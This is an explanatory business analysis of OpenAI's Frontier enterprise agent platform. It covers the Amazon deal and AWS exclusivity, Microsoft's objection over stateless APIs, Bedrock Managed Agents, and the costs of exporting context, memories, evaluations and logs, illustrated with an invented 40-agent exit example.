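Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due at the start and the other $35 billion dependent on conditions that the companies didn't name. The news site GeekWire looked for those conditions in filings with the US securities regulator. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, GeekWire found that Amazon would owe the $35 billion if OpenAI met certain undisclosed conditions or sold shares to the public before 2029. InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for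 Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* describes the undisclosed conditions as milestones redacted from the filings. Both articles add that Amazon's remaining commitment ends if the cloud partnership does.

OpenAI is also paying Amazon. It already had a $38 billion agreement to buy computing from AWS, and it added $100 billion over eight years, twice the maximum Amazon might invest in OpenAI. It promised to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips, partly to run Frontier. According to InfoQ, commenters on Hacker News worried about this kind of circular financing.

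For someone buying Frontier, the link between the investment and the partnership matters more than the circularity. As much as $35 billion for OpenAI could depend on good relations with Amazon, and letting Google sell Frontier too might put that money at risk. Nobody outside the companies knows whether letting Google sell it would be enough to end the partnership, but the risk gives OpenAI a strong reason to respect the exclusivity, even where more sellers would win it more customers.

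### Stateless and stateful service

The two companies also planned a "Stateful Runtime Environment" to run OpenAI-powered agents on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. The word "stateful" turned out to matter legally as well as technically.

A stateless service treats every request as if it were the first. Suppose a customer writes on Monday that her coat hasn't arrived, and the complaints agent asks the courier to search for it. On Wednesday the courier replies that the parcel is lost. If the agent uses a stateless service, the retailer's software has to save the complaint, the order and the request to the courier, then send them all again with the courier's reply. A stateful service keeps them, so the software only has to pass on the reply.

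OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) points out that developers who use stateless services have to work out how to store state, handle errors and resume long tasks safely. This is harder than saving a few messages. If the retailer's program crashes after the agent pays a refund but before it records the payment, the restarted agent may pay again. OpenAI said the new runtime would carry forward an agent's memory, its progress through a task and the limits on its permissions.

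The distinction between stateless and stateful products mattered legally because of OpenAI's older partnership with Microsoft. In a joint statement with OpenAI on the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft (2026) said that Azure remained the exclusive provider of stateless APIs for OpenAI's models and would handle any stateless calls that resulted from the Amazon partnership. OpenAI and Amazon interpreted a stateful runtime as a different kind of product, which AWS could host. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* says the distinction may be "clever legal engineering" but is also a real technical change.

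The distinction between stateful and stateless services is blurry. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so even a stateful runtime has to send it the saved context each time the agent needs another decision. The retailer would see a stateful service, but the runtime inside it would be making a series of calls that look stateless. If Microsoft's exclusive right covered those calls, AWS could not answer them on its own machines. The full contract isn't public, so it isn't clear whether Microsoft's lawyers saw it this way.

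### Azure or AWS, depending on the seller

The joint statement also said that OpenAI's own products, "including Frontier, will continue to be hosted on Azure". This seems to conflict with the Amazon announcement, which gave AWS the right to distribute Frontier and assigned some of Amazon's chips to Frontier.

In an article it corrected on 9 March, VentureBeat explained how both could be true. Customers who buy Frontier from OpenAI get a version that runs on Azure, while those who buy it through AWS get one that runs entirely on AWS. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* and InfoQ describe the same split, and InfoQ adds that the models behind the AWS version run on Bedrock. This account is probably right, although neither company states it explicitly in its announcement and the three outlets may all have relied on the same briefing.

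Neither version suits a retailer that keeps everything on Google Cloud. Its agents might run there, but their shared business context would sit on Azure or AWS, and some of the retailer's data would have to go to one of those clouds too.

Some companies' contracts make this a serious obstacle. After OpenAI's models became generally available on Bedrock in June, InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* quoted an engineering manager whose employer names its data processors in its contracts with customers. Adding a new processor can take months of negotiation. If the retailer's contracts were similar and already named Amazon, it could probably approve the AWS version of Frontier more easily than the Azure one.

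A customer would still have to ask whether OpenAI could see its data. Customers who use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock don't have to share data with OpenAI, according to Amazon (2026). Neither company appears to have made the same promise about Frontier, and OpenAI's engineers usually help install the platform, so they may need some access anyway.

### Microsoft's objection

In the February statement, Microsoft said it was "excited" to see what OpenAI and Amazon would build. But in March The Information reported that Microsoft executives thought the planned AWS product might violate the company's exclusive rights, as The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* recounts. On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI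 cloud deal, FT reports* (2026).

The dispute was over whether AWS could host Frontier without breaking Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which required access to OpenAI's models through APIs to go through Azure, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership* reports that Microsoft thought the AWS deal might violate the "spirit, if not the letter" of its contract.

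Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026) quotes an unnamed person familiar with Microsoft's position, who told the Financial Times, "We will sue them if they breach it." In public, Microsoft said only that it was confident OpenAI would meet its obligations. Microsoft never sued, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and the threat may have been mainly a way to get better terms.

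Microsoft stood to both gain and lose from sales of Frontier through AWS. It held a 27% stake in OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and it received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from partnerships with other clouds. But Azure would lose the computing work, and Amazon could use Frontier to attract customers who might otherwise have moved to Azure.

### The revised agreement

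On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft that removed the obstacle. "OpenAI can now serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider," it wrote. Microsoft's rights no longer depend on whether a product is stateful or stateless.

Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that these payments were for OpenAI products that Microsoft resold on its cloud, and presents their end as what Microsoft got for giving up exclusivity. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, but the total is now capped. The Next Web reports that the rate is still 20%.

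OpenAI's products also ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. A company that bought Frontier through AWS might therefore get new features later than one that bought it from OpenAI. OpenAI hasn't said how this works for Frontier. For a different product, ChatGPT Enterprise, it promises that customers who buy through AWS will get new features at the same time as everyone else.

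### Bedrock Managed Agents

The day after the revised agreement, OpenAI and AWS launched three products in limited preview: OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Codex on Bedrock, and Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents (OpenAI, 2026). The launch did not include the Frontier platform.

The Decoder identifies Managed Agents as the Stateful Runtime Environment under a new name. In a comparison of Amazon's agent services written the same week, dgallitelli (2026) treated the Stateful Runtime Environment as still to come. But AWS's current product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, describes a managed runtime that handles memory and preserves context through long assignments, which is most of what OpenAI promised in February.

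OpenAI supplies the models and the harness it built for Codex. AWS supplies nearly everything else, including the computing environment, through its AgentCore service. If the retailer built its complaints agent this way, an OpenAI model would decide that the late coat needs a refund. OpenAI's harness would give the model the customer's history and call the payment tool when the model requested it. AWS would run the harness and the model on its own computers, and the agent's AWS identity would determine which databases it could open. The service also logs every action an agent takes, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026).

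Managers may not find what they need in those logs. Marek Porycki, a strategic adviser whom InfoQ quoted in June, noted that CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records a call to a model but not "the decision rights". The retailer could see from the logs that the agent had called the payment tool, but not whether anyone had authorized it to pay $240. Frontier's permissions and evaluations are supposed to help with this, so Managed Agents doesn't make Frontier redundant.

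Other vendors' models apparently don't work in Managed Agents. Amazon describes the service as "optimized for OpenAI models", which doesn't rule out others, but dgallitelli's comparison lists only OpenAI's. Developers who want a choice can use the AgentCore harness, a separate AWS product whose documentation lists Bedrock, OpenAI and Google Gemini among the model providers. According to dgallitelli, a developer can switch from Claude to an OpenAI model between turns of a conversation.

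On 2 December Amazon introduced a parallel service, Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which uses Anthropic's harness and is also in preview. AWS customers therefore have plenty of choice, but they have to choose among separate services. If the retailer built its complaints agent on OpenAI's version and later decided Claude was better at the job, it would have to move the agent to another service and might not be able to take everything the agent had stored.

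The runtime has taken longer than OpenAI and Amazon suggested. In February they expected to launch it "in the next few months", but on 1 December OpenAI (2026) described Managed Agents as in public preview, so more customers can try it but it isn't finished yet. The models have become available much faster, with Amazon making Astra generally available on Bedrock in September.

Managed Agents also gives Amazon its own product to sell. Amazon expects AgentCore to provide authorization, agent discovery, monitoring and evaluation as customers' use of agents grows, and OpenAI promises most of these in Frontier. Amazon, the only outside seller of Frontier, is therefore also a competitor. Its salespeople could offer the retailer OpenAI's models and harness with Amazon's own management tools instead of Frontier.

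### Whether the exclusivity still holds

Neither OpenAI nor Amazon appears to have announced an end to AWS's exclusive right to sell Frontier. The April agreement probably didn't end it, because that agreement was between OpenAI and Microsoft, which could drop its own objection to sales on other clouds but not waive Amazon's right. OpenAI says it can serve all its products on any cloud, but it could still be bound by a separate promise to Amazon not to do so with Frontier.

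OpenAI's later deals fit this reading. In October, OpenAI announced that its models and Codex were coming to Google Cloud. The deal, also covered in Fried's *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (2026), doesn't include the Frontier platform. In November, Haranas's *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (2026) described what OpenAI offers in the three companies' cloud marketplaces. Google's and Oracle's offers didn't include Frontier.

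Neither did Amazon's. AWS may sell Frontier privately, as OpenAI seems to, but no customer appears to have said publicly that it bought the platform through AWS. The AWS version could be in use at a few large companies or still be mostly a plan.

| Seller | Other OpenAI products it sells | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its full range | Sold by negotiation; reportedly runs on Azure |
| AWS | Models, Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and, in preview, Managed Agents | Only outside cloud seller under the February agreement; reportedly runs on AWS |
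| Google Cloud | Models and Codex | No announced right to sell it |
| Oracle | API access, Codex and ChatGPT Work, for US customers | No announced right to sell it |
| Microsoft | Models | Hosts the version OpenAI sells; no announced right to sell it |

Microsoft's position is the least certain. Its license covers OpenAI's models and products, so it might be able to offer some of Frontier's technology under its own name. It has shown no sign of wanting to, and it already has Agent 365 to sell.

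### More clouds, one outside seller

OpenAI has become much less dependent on one cloud since Frontier's launch. In early 2026, Azure was the only cloud provider that offered OpenAI's leading models. Amazon, Google and Oracle now offer them too. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, told Haranas that the Google arrangement was only starting, with a few customers in pilots. Frontier itself has gone from one cloud to two, at least nominally. That compares well with the rival platforms from Microsoft and Google, which each run on their maker's own cloud.

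The wider choice of clouds helps Frontier's customers less than it helps developers. The retailer can buy a model from Google, pay for it out of its $10 million commitment and keep its data where it is. But to get Frontier, it has to sign a contract with OpenAI or Amazon, and nothing it pays will count toward the commitment. If Frontier cost $1 million and replaced work the retailer had planned to do on Google Cloud, the retailer could end up paying OpenAI for the platform and still owing Google for computing it no longer needed.

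The exclusivity is a smaller restriction than it might seem, because any company can still buy directly from OpenAI. For the retailer, the main drawback is probably a lost discount and some extra paperwork. A company that already uses AWS may lose nothing. Companies that can't let customer data leave Google Cloud or their own buildings have a more serious problem, because no seller offers a version of Frontier that runs where they need it.

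## What a customer could take away if it left Frontier

OpenAI has published nothing about how customers would leave Frontier. The retailer might want to leave two years after buying it, because another company has a better model or OpenAI has raised its price.

Frontier could be very hard to leave even if it accepted every vendor's agents and connected to every system, because the retailer would be adding to it every day. Staff correct the complaints agent, and it stores the corrections. Someone decides which of two refund policies applies and records the answer in the business context. Managers write tests, and administrators adjust permissions. After two years, these additions may be worth more than the agents themselves, since a competitor could supply a new complaints agent in a week but couldn't supply the corrections. Openness to outside agents can even make leaving harder, because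 each agent the retailer brings in adds to what is stored in Frontier.

Emily Winks calls this "context lock-in" in Atlan's *OpenAI Frontier: The Data Governance Problem No One's Talking About*. She argues that companies know to negotiate for the right to export their raw data but tend to overlook the definitions, policies and permissions built up around it. She also worries about access to records. If a regulator asks a retailer why its agent refused a refund three years ago and the log is on OpenAI's servers, the retailer's ability to answer may depend on whether it is still a customer.

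Atlan sells a competing product for storing business context, so it gains if companies are afraid to keep theirs in Frontier. The retailer would also have to ask how it could leave Atlan. Winks still calls adopting Frontier "a low-risk decision" for a company that keeps its context in a system it controls and lets Frontier read it from there.

*Your harness, your memory* (Chase, 2026) makes a similar argument about what agents learn. Harrison Chase runs LangChain, which offers a rival harness. He had used an email assistant for months when someone deleted it by accident. He made a new one from the same template, found it much worse, and had to teach it his preferences and tone again. This is one person's experience with one agent, but a company that left Frontier without its agents' memories would have the same problem with many agents.

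Chase distinguishes three degrees of dependence. The mildest is storing a conversation on a model maker's servers, where another company's model can't resume it. Using a closed harness is worse, because even if it leaves memory files on the customer's computer, nobody outside the vendor knows how another harness should use them. The worst is having the whole harness and the long-term memory behind the vendor's API, where the customer may not be able to see the memory. Frontier could come close to the worst case when OpenAI hosts the agents, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about Frontier's memory to be sure.

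### Dresser's internal memo

Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, has described the same effect as an advantage for OpenAI. In April 2026 The Verge published her leaked internal memo on the company's plans for selling to businesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* reports that the memo presented Frontier as "the default platform for enterprise agents". Dresser wrote that deeper integration raises switching costs, and that each workflow a customer runs through the platform makes OpenAI harder to remove. She added, "That is how we move from product vendor to operating infrastructure." She also wanted customers to adopt several OpenAI products because that "makes us harder to replace". Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* quotes other parts of the memo and also names Dresser as its author.

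OpenAI has publicly promised that customers can keep the agents and applications they already have. The memo is consistent with that promise because it is about what customers add after joining. If it left Frontier, the retailer could keep every agent it had brought but lose everything those agents had learned there.

The memo also doesn't say that OpenAI would stop customers from exporting anything. Switching costs also rise when a product is good, and most companies that sell business software surely hope for this. But Dresser was telling colleagues that OpenAI benefits when leaving gets harder, so customers shouldn't expect good export tools unless they ask for them, preferably before they sign.

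### What could move, part by part

OpenAI doesn't appear to have documented a way to export any part of a Frontier deployment. The "repeatable patterns" mentioned on its product page seem to be ways of working, not stored data. The best public guide to what a customer could take is the documentation for OpenAI's developer products, especially the Agents API, though Frontier may work differently.

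The retailer's source data is the easiest to take, because OpenAI says Frontier uses it where it already is. Files that agents have produced take a little more work, because the Agents API lets a customer list them but only download them one at a time. Collecting 5,000 refund reports therefore takes a short program and 5,000 requests.

Connectors built on MCP should also remain usable, since any other platform that supports the standard can call the same servers. The retailer would have to issue new credentials and check the permissions again. A customer would need to replace any connectors that OpenAI wrote for its own products. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* describes a registry that holds both kinds, with ready-made connectors for Dropbox, Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams alongside other companies' MCP servers. If OpenAI's engineers wrote a connector during installation, the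 contract should specify who owns the code.

An agent's instructions are mostly text. A customer can use the Agents API to retrieve an agent's stored definition, including its custom instructions. OpenAI also lets customers retrieve the contents of "skills", reusable instructions for particular tasks. But according to the documentation, custom instructions are added to default ones that every agent gets, so the retailer's own text might produce different behavior elsewhere, even with the same model. With a different model, someone would have to adjust the wording and test it again. Chase thinks changing prompts is "not that hard", which is probably right for one agent, but changing them for forty agents would be harder.

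Business context would be much harder to move. The retailer can write "a customer is anyone who bought something in the past year" in any document, but Frontier's layer is also supposed to link that definition to fields in several systems. There may be standard ways to export some of this, but without documentation a buyer can't know whether Frontier would return the definitions and the links, only the definitions, or neither. In the worst case, staff would have to map the systems again and repeat old arguments about definitions because nobody wrote down the reasons for them.

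Memories have no widely accepted format. Chase says even basic questions are still unsettled, such as what an agent should remember and how the harness should show it to the model. If Frontier stores memories as readable notes, the retailer could at least copy the text and test whether a new agent can use it. If it stores them in a form that only OpenAI's software can use, the new agent would start without them. Some of the lost memories would be out of date or wrong, but the retailer would rather choose which ones to drop.

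The retailer might be able to take its evaluation records with it. OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes a widely used open-source testing tool, and would build its technology into Frontier. If Frontier keeps tests in Promptfoo's format, the retailer could run them on another platform's agents. It could also keep its old scores as a record. But to compare its old agents fairly with the new ones, it would need to use the same tests and the same grading model.

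Whether the retailer can keep its agents' identities depends largely on who issues them. If the retailer's own directory does, the retailer can cancel Frontier's access and connect the next platform. If Frontier does, the retailer has to create a new account for each agent and copy its permissions. OpenAI's general API can retrieve groups and roles, which would help with the copying, but OpenAI hasn't said that the API covers agents in Frontier.

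Logs have the clearest export route. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* says customers can export traces of Agents API sessions in the OpenTelemetry format, which ServiceNow also uses to monitor agents on the large clouds. The retailer has to copy its old logs before its account closes, but it doesn't have to rebuild them. The copies may have gaps, because the API doesn't indicate whether it cut a command's output short. For Frontier, OpenAI promises detailed logs but hasn't specified a format for exporting them.

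### When OpenAI closed its own products

OpenAI's customers have already had to move off several of its products. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the Assistants API, an older service for building agents, which shut down on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. The service kept customers' conversations in "threads", and OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* said OpenAI would not provide an automated tool for moving them to the replacement. The guide also told developers to turn each assistant into a reusable prompt, a stored set of instructions. In June OpenAI announced that it was retiring reusable prompts too, so developers who had followed the guide had to move those instructions again, this time into their own code.

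On the same day in June, OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents, and Evals, its platform for testing them, on 30 November. It had promoted both at its developer conference less than eight months before the announcement, according to mcp.directory's *OpenAI is winding down Agent Builder and Evals*. Both tools belonged to AgentKit, and OpenAI's spokesperson had told TechTarget that AgentKit would be part of Frontier. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how the decision affected Frontier's customers.

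Agent Builder and Evals were easier to leave. Agent Builder could export workflows to code, and OpenAI published instructions for moving tests from Evals to Promptfoo. OpenAI has therefore provided usable ways to leave when it wanted customers to move. But in each case it was mostly sending them to another product that it owned or was buying, so it had less reason to make the move difficult than if they were going to Anthropic.

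### Hidden reasoning and the ARC-AGI-3 test

Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, drew an argument about lock-in from a test that OpenAI had published for another purpose. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules an AI agent has to work out by playing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the test's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

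OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, summarized older material when the history grew too long. On the public games, the model's score, which measures how efficiently it plays compared with people, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also used about a sixth as many output tokens, the small units of text a model generates. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

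*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* explains that OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and the compacted summary. A developer can save them and send them back to OpenAI but can't read them or translate them for another company's model. OpenAI's *Compaction* confirms that the summary is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". If the retailer moves its complaints agent to another company's model three days into a search for a lost parcel, the new agent can have the messages, the courier's replies and a written handover, but not the hidden reasoning that helped the first agent work well. The retailer would have the same problem if it wanted an OpenAI model to plan a task and Claude to carry it out.

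Mozilla.ai is promoting Otari, its own open-source product for managing models, but it acknowledges that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, encrypt their models' reasoning. A customer that left OpenAI for either of them would replace one closed format with another.

Newer results suggest that hidden state still matters a great deal. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses on games that aren't public. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting. With OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 98.6% and cost about a third less. At low effort the gap was wider, 17.5% against 98%. Portable memory seems to lose only part of the benefit, since Astra still scored 62.7% at its highest effort when its whole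 memory was in notes that a customer could read and copy.

Mozilla.ai suspects that such scores overstate the model's ability. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, was less concerned about OpenAI's July result. He considers general-purpose settings fair if every API user can use them and the tester reports the settings and cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Whether the scores are fair hardly matters to the retailer, which will want the settings on if its agents do better with them.

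These experiments, however, compared the same model with and without certain features, so they did not measure what a customer would lose by leaving OpenAI. If the retailer moved to Claude, its new agents could use Anthropic's equivalent features, so their performance wouldn't drop the way Sol's score did without such features. The retailer would mainly lose the hidden state of unfinished tasks, and it could avoid most of that loss by finishing open complaints on the old platform and sending new complaints to the new platform.

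ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test the lessons an agent builds up over two years, which are different from the hidden reasoning. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most complaints. OpenAI hasn't said how Frontier stores reasoning or memories. The results are good evidence that an agent's state is valuable, but much weaker evidence about how much of it a Frontier customer would lose.

### Open-source code and closed state

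OpenAI can fairly argue that customers get something in return for depending on it. When it launched the Agents API, it quoted Jack Weissenberger, Ciridae's chief technology officer, as saying that Ciridae's evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and that its agents responded four times as fast. OpenAI chose the quotation, which doesn't explain what the evaluation measured. Still, a gain like that could be worth a difficult exit later, since the retailer loses money on every wrong refund and may never leave.

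OpenAI has also published part of the technology as open source, including the core code of the Codex harness, which the Agents API runs on. Developers can inspect how the harness coordinates the model, its tools and its context, and could build on that code if they stopped using the hosted service. OpenAI's Agents SDK is open source too. In 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new tools for building AI agents* reported that the SDK also worked with other companies' models if they followed the Chat Completions API format.

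Open code doesn't make the stored state portable. Chase points out that Codex produces encrypted summaries even though its source code is public. The hosted service also keeps each session's state on OpenAI's side, according to OpenAI's *Agents API*. OpenAI now calls Chat Completions "legacy" and recommends its newer Responses API, partly because the newer API retains reasoning. Developers who stay with Chat Completions, the format that other companies' models understand, may therefore get worse results from OpenAI's models.

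A customer can use OpenAI's harness and keep much of the rest. Rasmus Wissmann, chief technology officer of Long Lake, said in the same announcement that OpenAI supplies the harness while "the environment, context, and UX stay ours" (UX is the interface people use). That is close to what Winks recommends. Frontier might also allow this if agents can read business context from a customer's own system without having to store a second version in OpenAI's.

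### An exit with 40 agents

This example uses invented figures to show where the work would fall. A retailer has run 40 agents on Frontier for two years, all on OpenAI's models, and is moving them to a platform that uses another company's models. The agents reach 12 systems, ten through MCP servers and two through connectors that work only with Frontier. The business context holds 600 definitions and rules. Thirty of the agents have learned something useful from experience. Frontier lets the retailer export only its logs and the text of its instructions.

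Reconnecting an MCP server takes one day, and rebuilding a proprietary connector takes 15 days. For each agent, staff need three days to adapt and test its instructions, three to rewrite its evaluations and one to set up its identity. They can restore four definitions a day, and they need six days to retrain each agent that had useful memories. The last column assumes that the retailer used MCP for all 12 systems and kept its own readable copies of its context, memories and tests.

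| Part | Moves freely | Has to be rebuilt | Days of work | Days with own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | All of it | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Connectors | 10 MCP servers | 2 proprietary connectors | 40 | 12 |
| Instructions | The text | Wording and tests for the new model | 120 | 120 |
| Business context | Nothing | 600 definitions and rules | 150 | 10 |
| Memories | Nothing | What 30 agents had learned | 180 | 30 |
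| Evaluations | Nothing | Tests for 40 agents | 120 | 10 |
| Identities | Nothing | 40 accounts and their permissions | 40 | 40 |
| Logs | All of them | Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **660** | **232** |

Rebuilding takes 640 of the 660 days. The other 20 are for the parts that move freely, with ten days to reconnect MCP servers and ten to export logs. At $1,000 a day, the exit costs $660,000. Ten people would need about three months to do the work, and the retailer would probably pay for both platforms during that time.

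Some of these losses would come with leaving any agent platform, because they all accumulate permissions and tests. Older software has the same problem. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) gives the example of Oracle's databases, which supported standard SQL, a language that other databases also understand. Many companies wrote their business rules in Oracle's own extension of SQL, so when they wanted to leave, they could move the standard code but had to rewrite the rest. Frontier customers may likewise be able to move their MCP connections but not the memories and definitions behind them.

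The retailer would have to do some of this work even if it stayed. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. Customers then have to test their agents on the replacement. If the retailer has to do that every year or two, much of the 120 days for adapting instructions isn't extra work caused by leaving.

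Keeping its own copies would save the retailer 428 days if it left Frontier. If staff spend 60 days a year keeping the copies up to date, that is 120 days over two years. On these numbers, keeping the copies is worth the work if the retailer thinks its chance of leaving is above about 28% (120 ÷ 428). If it stayed, the copies would still strengthen its position in negotiating the next contract with OpenAI, because it could leave more easily.
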